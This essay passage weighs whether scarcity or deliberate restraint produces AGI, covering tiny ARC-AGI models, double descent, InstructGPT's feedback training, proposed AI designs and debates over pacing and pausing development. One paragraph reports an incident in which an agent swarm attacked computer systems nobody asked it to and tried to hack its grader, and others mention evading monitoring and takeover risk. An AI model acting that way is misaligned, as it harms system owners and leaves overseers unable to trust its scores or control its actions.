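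This is a good reason to distrust high scores that come from enormous amounts of search, but current models are nowhere near searching enough to make learning unnecessary on hard problems. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers that are 100 tokens long. Even a run of 130 billion tokens, like OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, covers a tiny fraction of them. The result also describes only what a model needs to learn to get the reward, and the model may learn more than that. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal before it starts to search. Achille and Soatto also note that many developers already penalize long reasoning.

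Their argument also conflicts with the argument from compression. A shortage of memory favors short rules, but a shortage of time favors storing as much as possible. In Achille and Soatto's example, an animal that has to act quickly may do better with many rules of thumb, such as how fast a feather falls, than with general laws of physics that take too long to apply. The rules of thumb would fail in a vacuum, but the animal never encounters one. So whether scarcity makes a system more general depends on what is scarce, and scarce time can make it less general.

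### Tiny models on ARC-AGI

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model of 2025 is the best-known case of a very small network doing well on a reasoning test. It has about 7 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's far larger o3 scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, though possibly on different puzzles.

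The model keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad itself, then revises the draft. It repeats this up to 16 times. The obvious explanation for its success is that a small network run repeatedly can replace a large one.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, using a version of the model that ARC Prize released.

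| Test on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Score |
|---|---|
| Official method: a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle | 40% |
| A single attempt | 29.25% |
| The vote, after the first recursion step only | 38.25% |
| The vote, with a blank or wrong puzzle label | 0% |

Recursion added only about two percentage points after the first step, while voting added almost eleven. The last row is the most damaging for any claim of generality, because the model has a learned label for each puzzle and solves nothing without the right one, even though the puzzle's grids are unchanged. A person can start on a new puzzle immediately, but *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) found that adapting such a model to new competition puzzles seems to require further training of both the labels and the network.

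Only the number of parameters was limited. Training used 1,000 altered versions of each example, with the colors swapped or the grids rotated and shifted.

Later work partly restores the case for recursion. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recursive models did much better than a non-recursive one on Sudoku and mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, however, the non-recursive model was already competitive, and every system tested did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reported better results than earlier recursive models, but still well below those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2, which can also do unrelated work such as writing a contract, has since come close to full marks on both benchmarks. The small recursive models are remarkably efficient at one family of puzzles, but there is no sign that being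 small made them general.

CompressARC, from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), is a better test of the scarcity view. It uses a network of only 76,000 parameters with no pretraining. For each puzzle, Liao and Gu trained the network from scratch on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of the grids, including the missing answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

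That is impressive for a system that has never seen another puzzle. It shows that compression can produce real generalization from a handful of examples, without massive pretraining. But people built the network to treat rotated and recolored grids alike. They chose this bias for these puzzles, and it is the sort a learner needs with so little data. CompressARC also keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next, so on its own the method can't build up the broad skills that most definitions of AGI require.

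### Little text and restricted chips

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits training data instead of model size. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. In the first year, the winning models did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. However, the tests were mostly about grammar and understanding sentences, and a model can be very good at both without being able to answer chemistry questions or write a program.

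Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, mostly without success. In the second year, the organizers found that even with data strictly limited, entries that used more training compute tended to score higher. The competition is good evidence that developers waste a lot of text, but not that a shortage of text makes a model more general.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a case where the developer worked under limits. US export controls kept the company from buying the best Nvidia chips, so it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a version with slower connections between chips. Its engineers rewrote the software that moves data between chips, reduced the memory the model needs for long texts, and used a mixture-of-experts design that runs only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Training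 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million excludes the research before the final training run.

The restrictions probably pushed DeepSeek to be more efficient, though it's hard to know what the company would have done with better chips. But V3 is the same kind of model as its rivals, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the model had plenty of data to learn from. A company with more chips can also copy the methods and use them to train something larger. DeepSeek's efficiency gets more out of scale, but it is little evidence about whether scarcity makes a learner general.

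### Why larger networks can generalize better

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, who later co-wrote an article in *Nature* arguing that AGI had arrived, showed with three colleagues that a model's error on new examples often falls as the model grows, rises to a peak when it has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Statisticians had long expected larger networks to do worse on new examples once they had enough parameters to store the old ones, as they should if abundance led to memorization.

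The simplest case is a model that adds up p randomly varying features, each multiplied by a parameter. Suppose it learns from n examples whose answers contain random noise with a variance of 1. On average, the noise adds this much to the squared error on new examples:

p ÷ (n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

n ÷ (p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, the results are:

| Parameters | Error from noise |
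|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 parameters, only one setting fits all 100 examples, noise included, and it tends to contain huge values that ruin predictions elsewhere. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many settings fit. Ordinary training that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest values, which spreads the noise thinly. The larger model has memorized every example and still does better on new ones. (The table leaves out the error from missing the true pattern, which can go either way as parameters are added.)

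This is the best reply to the claim that a learner must be short of memory to generalize. The large model tends toward simple solutions because of how it is trained, not because it lacks room for complex ones. Restraint can still be useful despite double descent, since a well-chosen penalty on large parameter values, which is a mild limit, can remove the peak in test error.

It also doesn't directly describe today's language models, which usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes instead training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, using very high learning rates. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorize little, then jump to a solution that generalizes the way people do. Gwern suggests brains may work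 this way, since they have a huge number of connections and little data.

The proposal combines many parameters with little data, so if it worked, neither side could simply claim to have been right. It is speculative, and Gwern rates it "unlikely" to be right. Developers could start with inexpensive tests on arithmetic and small images.

### Requirements for any general intelligence

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) lists 23 "non-reducible constraints" on general intelligence. The word "constraint" is misleading in this debate because Bakshi uses it to mean a requirement, not a shortage. The paper examines six in depth: symbols connected to the world, causal reasoning, a body, participation in a culture, participation in institutions, and an understanding of other agents' incentives.

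A property makes the list only if it is necessary for any general intelligence, not just typical of people, and at least two independent fields support it. This is the right test, but it's hard to apply when humans are the only example. Bakshi admits that the case for necessity is weaker for some entries, including embodiment.

Bakshi discusses scarcity mainly under the topic of embodiment, arguing that limited calories constrained the size of the human brain and that physical vulnerability shaped how people plan. Bakshi leaves open whether an AI that develops amid abundance therefore lacks something essential or is merely different. The paper gives little support to the view that scarcity produces AGI.

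Bakshi's main argument is against scale, and it draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that economics can't be translated into physics. Money can be coins, paper or entries in a database, so no physical description fits all money and nothing else. Bakshi thinks the 23 requirements are separate in the same way, and that progress on one therefore doesn't by itself bring progress on the others. Bakshi concludes that neither scaling alone nor any single advance in design can produce AGI.

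That conclusion doesn't follow. Strength and endurance are different, and neither explains the other, but one training program can improve both. Scale might likewise improve both causal reasoning and the understanding of incentives, even if they are separate requirements, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

One of Bakshi's predictions is that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't carry over to causal reasoning. The prediction would fail if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year. This is unusually specific for a theory of what AGI needs, though a high correlation could also arise because richer companies improve everything at once.

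Newer results weaken the evidence the paper already offers. Bakshi takes the drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 to show that gains don't transfer, and cites a best competition result of about 24% on the second test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in the month the paper appeared. Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3 fits Bakshi's pattern of scores collapsing on each new test, but in September Astra did far better with the same harness.

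## Whether deliberately limiting development can lead to AGI

Limits can also apply to the people who build AI. Most people who call for such limits want to make AI safer, not to reach AGI. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "capability restraint", the ability to steer development and hold it back when safety requires it. The idea that limits on development lead to AGI can mean three things:

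- Slow, constrained development produces general intelligence that hurried development can't.
- Shaping a model's behavior makes more of its ability usable.
- Limits decide when AGI arrives and what kind of AGI it is.

### Does general intelligence need time?

*The Vision Pathway*, which a new user posted on LessWrong under the heading *innovation requires dedicated time*, argues that AGI needs slow development. It proposes replacing the race for speed and scale with a study of a robot over several years. The robot would have a weak battery to make it set priorities and little internet access to make it learn from its surroundings and from people. While the robot rested, a background process would move new knowledge into permanent blocks of its network, where later learning couldn't overwrite it. A tamper-proof ledger would record the robot's ethical rules, its major lessons and every human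 intervention.

The post contains no experiments, data or citations, and LessWrong's moderators decided that it didn't quite meet their bar for new users. The memory design is its most concrete part. Permanent memory blocks would prevent forgetting, but they would also stop the robot from correcting anything it had learned wrongly, including its ethical rules.

One better argument for the same conclusion is that some lessons take calendar time, but this is no reason to slow everything else down. Finding out whether a new employee will still be doing well in a year takes a year, however many chips a company has. The company can start that trial today and train bigger models while it runs.

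Haste could also lead companies to put nearly all their money into whichever approach is ahead and neglect one that would have worked. If LeCun is right about language models, that is happening now. A slower industry might fund a wider range of approaches, or it might spend less on all of them. The current race did produce reasoning models, the biggest change of method in recent years.

Nobody has tested the claim properly. That would require building two systems with the same compute and data, one in six months and the other over six years, and seeing whether only the slow one became general.

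### What InstructGPT gained from feedback

There is much better evidence that shaping behavior makes ability usable. GPT-3 was built to continue text, so if a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They did this in three steps:

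1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning (RL) trained the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

In the last step, the model tried to maximize

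r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability before the RL step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is a restraint built into training. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as before, this term subtracts 4.6β from r.

The penalty matters because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it was trained on. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this later in 2022, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and training smaller ones to imitate it. As RL moved a language model further from its starting point, its score from the smaller reward models kept rising, but its score from the large one rose and then fell. So beyond some point, limiting training gives a better model.

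People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

The small InstructGPT model was much better than GPT-3 at giving people what they had asked for, though it didn't know more. The RL step lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back in reversed most of the drop. The largest InstructGPT model still did better than the smallest.

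In later studies, the effect on capability depended on how developers shaped the model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards, so the feedback hardly changed what it could do. It also made the model worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Training on abrupt refusals made it refuse nearly all of them but lowered its average score on reasoning tests by roughly 30 points. Training on examples that included reasoning lowered the score by only about 7 points, but the model answered many more harmful requests than it did after training on abrupt refusals.

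Bad behavior can also make a capable system unusable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. No sensible employer would let such agents work alone, however skilled they were. Better behavior may therefore be necessary for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because that definition requires autonomy, but it matters much less under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which adds up test scores.

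### Designs that leave something out

Some researchers would limit what developers build instead of how fast they build it. One is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. He treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent at one task. A self-driving car is also autonomous but still narrow, while a chatbot is general and fairly intelligent but does little on its own. Aguirre wants governments to keep developers from combining all three traits at a high level, and thinks that tools with one or two of them could provide most of the benefits.

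Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two theories, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and 10% under the second, the system would calculate a 66% chance that the drug works. The doctor would then decide whether to use it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guard that blocks another AI's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

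Such a system could easily become an agent. A short program could query it for the likely result of each available action, carry out the action with the best predicted result, and repeat. The Scientist AI's safety therefore depends partly on who can use it and what they connect it to.

In 2019, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, described a third design called comprehensive AI services. Many separate systems would each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. One of those tasks would be developing new services, so the systems together could eventually do almost anything, though no single system would need broad abilities or long-term goals.

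Gwern argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools in the market because agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can choose the experiences they learn from. Companies have since moved quickly from chatbots to agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents were a little like Drexler's picture, except that they all ran the same general model.

Whether any of these designs would be AGI depends on the definition.

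| | OpenAI's charter | *Levels of AGI* | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general, intelligent tool with little autonomy | No, because the charter requires high autonomy | Possibly, because the paper rates autonomy separately | Possibly, if it has lasting memory |
| Scientist AI | No, because people make the decisions | Possibly, if good answers count as doing the task | Possibly, if it can store what it learns |
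| Comprehensive AI services | Possibly, if they need little human direction | Only if the whole collection counts as one system | Only if the whole collection counts as one system |

Legg and Hutter's formula scores a rule for choosing actions, so it can't score the Scientist AI until someone connects that AI to a program that acts. To score well under Chollet's definition, Drexler's services would have to develop new services from little experience. A collection of services that needed millions of examples to develop each new one might do every job in the economy and still score badly.

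Leaving out autonomy doesn't make any of these systems more general. Developers would still need good world models, efficient learning or whatever else AGI requires. These proposals are therefore about what kind of AGI people build, or whether they build it at all.

### What Anthropic has slowed down

Most of the current debate is about slowing AI down, not redesigning it. In September 2026, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

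*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", and instead proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The laws would also make a company wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement that happens without human involvement.

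Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and Amodei said it could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls that delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

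The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated what these measures would do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
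| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay has little effect because research continues during it. Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another and keep each out of research for a while. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and thinks the 2 to 3 day figure is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down more than the late start.

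In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now likens the offer to slowing to 85 km/h. Even if models took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

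Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, makes a bolder claim for slowing down, that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if haste caused costly setbacks. Suppose extra care takes c weeks and lowers the chance of a serious setback from p₁ to p₂, and a setback costs D weeks. Taking care gets a developer to AGI sooner, on average, if

c < (p₁ − p₂) × D

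If a six-week delay lowered the chance of a setback from 20% to 10%, it would save time on average only if the setback lasted more than 60 weeks. A serious accident could well cause a setback that long if governments reacted by stopping development. But nobody knows how much a six-week delay would lower the risk.

### Limits based on loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit when he published the company's loss curve. Developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan summarizes the idea, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

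A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute, because loss falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better methods. A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the cap allows the equivalent of almost 16 times as much compute after three years. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute for this reason.

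Developers might reach such a limit quickly. Suppose they set it at a loss of 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that limit in less than five months at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, but would have needed almost three years at the earlier rate.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. Loss misses what models gain from RL, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 on a capability index. Developers could also cheat by changing their training in ways that raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be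 extremely capable.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic trains models in thousands of RL environments, which consist of tasks and graders, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

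A strict limit on loss could change what kind of AGI arrives. The first AGI might come less from predicting human text and more from pursuing rewards. Ivanov's results suggest that the limit would slow progress but not stop it. If the results held at the leading companies, a year's progress would take almost two years, or possibly less if companies moved the compute they saved into RL.

### Christiano's call for a pause

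Paul Christiano, who helped invent the kind of training from human feedback that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He recently joined OpenAI's board but gave this view as a private citizen, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and a roughly 10% risk that AI takes over in that time.

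The argument for doing this now is that slowing down may be much harder later. A company that became alarmed in the middle of an intelligence explosion could stop, but someone might steal its model and continue. Good security would give the company the option of waiting. Christiano hopes that AI will help to solve alignment during the explosion, and gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, endorses the interview's message.

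Christiano's proposed pause on algorithm development targets the progress that the speed argument relies on. If AGI needs a new way of learning, the pause would delay it for as long as the pause lasts, however many chips companies have, but companies could still reach AGI during the pause if all they need is more compute. Erdil, who thinks an intelligence explosion is much less likely, told Patel that it is too early to pause.

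### If competitors don't stop

The usual objection to limiting development is that a company that stops will fall behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. If only one company stops, that may affect who builds AGI more than when it is built.

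Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can pause and then resume if the others don't follow. It would define the pause in its own terms and move its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, so a company that is three months ahead and waits two months for an answer would lose at most two months of its lead. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, since it would later have to act on ambiguous evidence of what its rivals were doing.

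China is a harder case for limiting development. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the objection about China by pointing to other ways of holding it back and to a lead large enough for reasonable precautions.

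Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the US lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the US to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the project would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's and Lifland's positions depend on how much time safety needs. A lead of 6 to 12 months is enough for Amodei's waiting periods but not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

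### If chips pile up during a pause

Another objection is that a pause could create a hardware overhang. Chips keep getting cheaper during the pause while developers are barred from using them for larger training runs, so when it ends, developers can go straight to a much larger run. AGI might then arrive almost as early as it would have without the pause, and more suddenly.

The size of the jump depends on which trends continue during the pause. The table is based on three annual trends: a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending grows 2.5-fold and better methods add another factor of 2.5. It shows the effect of a two-year pause on larger training runs if all three trends resume afterwards.

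| What continues during the pause | Effective compute for the next run, relative to the last one | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper | 2.3 times | About 20 months |
| Chips get cheaper and companies keep buying more | 14 times | About 10 months |
| Chips get cheaper, companies keep buying more and methods improve | 88 times | None |

In the last row, progress catches up completely, but the objection is weaker if a pause also stops research on methods, as Christiano's would. Developers would also catch up more slowly than the table shows, because they would have to make a far larger run work on the first attempt, and small experiments might miss methods that help only at large scale.

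A sudden jump would still be risky, because it would skip the intermediate models that Amodei wants researchers to study. Governments could reduce that risk by ending the pause gradually. If they capped each new run at twice the compute of the last and required three months between runs, a 14-fold increase would take almost a year.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite worry. In wolajacy's view, only the investment boom and Moore's law drive AI forward. A pause would probably end the boom, money would be slow to return, and progress would then depend on better chips alone. This conflicts with the overhang objection, which is strongest when companies keep buying chips throughout the pause. A pause that frightened investors away would leave a much smaller stock of unused hardware.

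In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) sees little risk that a halt to AI development would last for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. Even without a boom, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1 billion in less than six years if compute kept getting cheaper at the recent rate. So if today's methods are enough for AGI, a temporary pause would probably only delay it.
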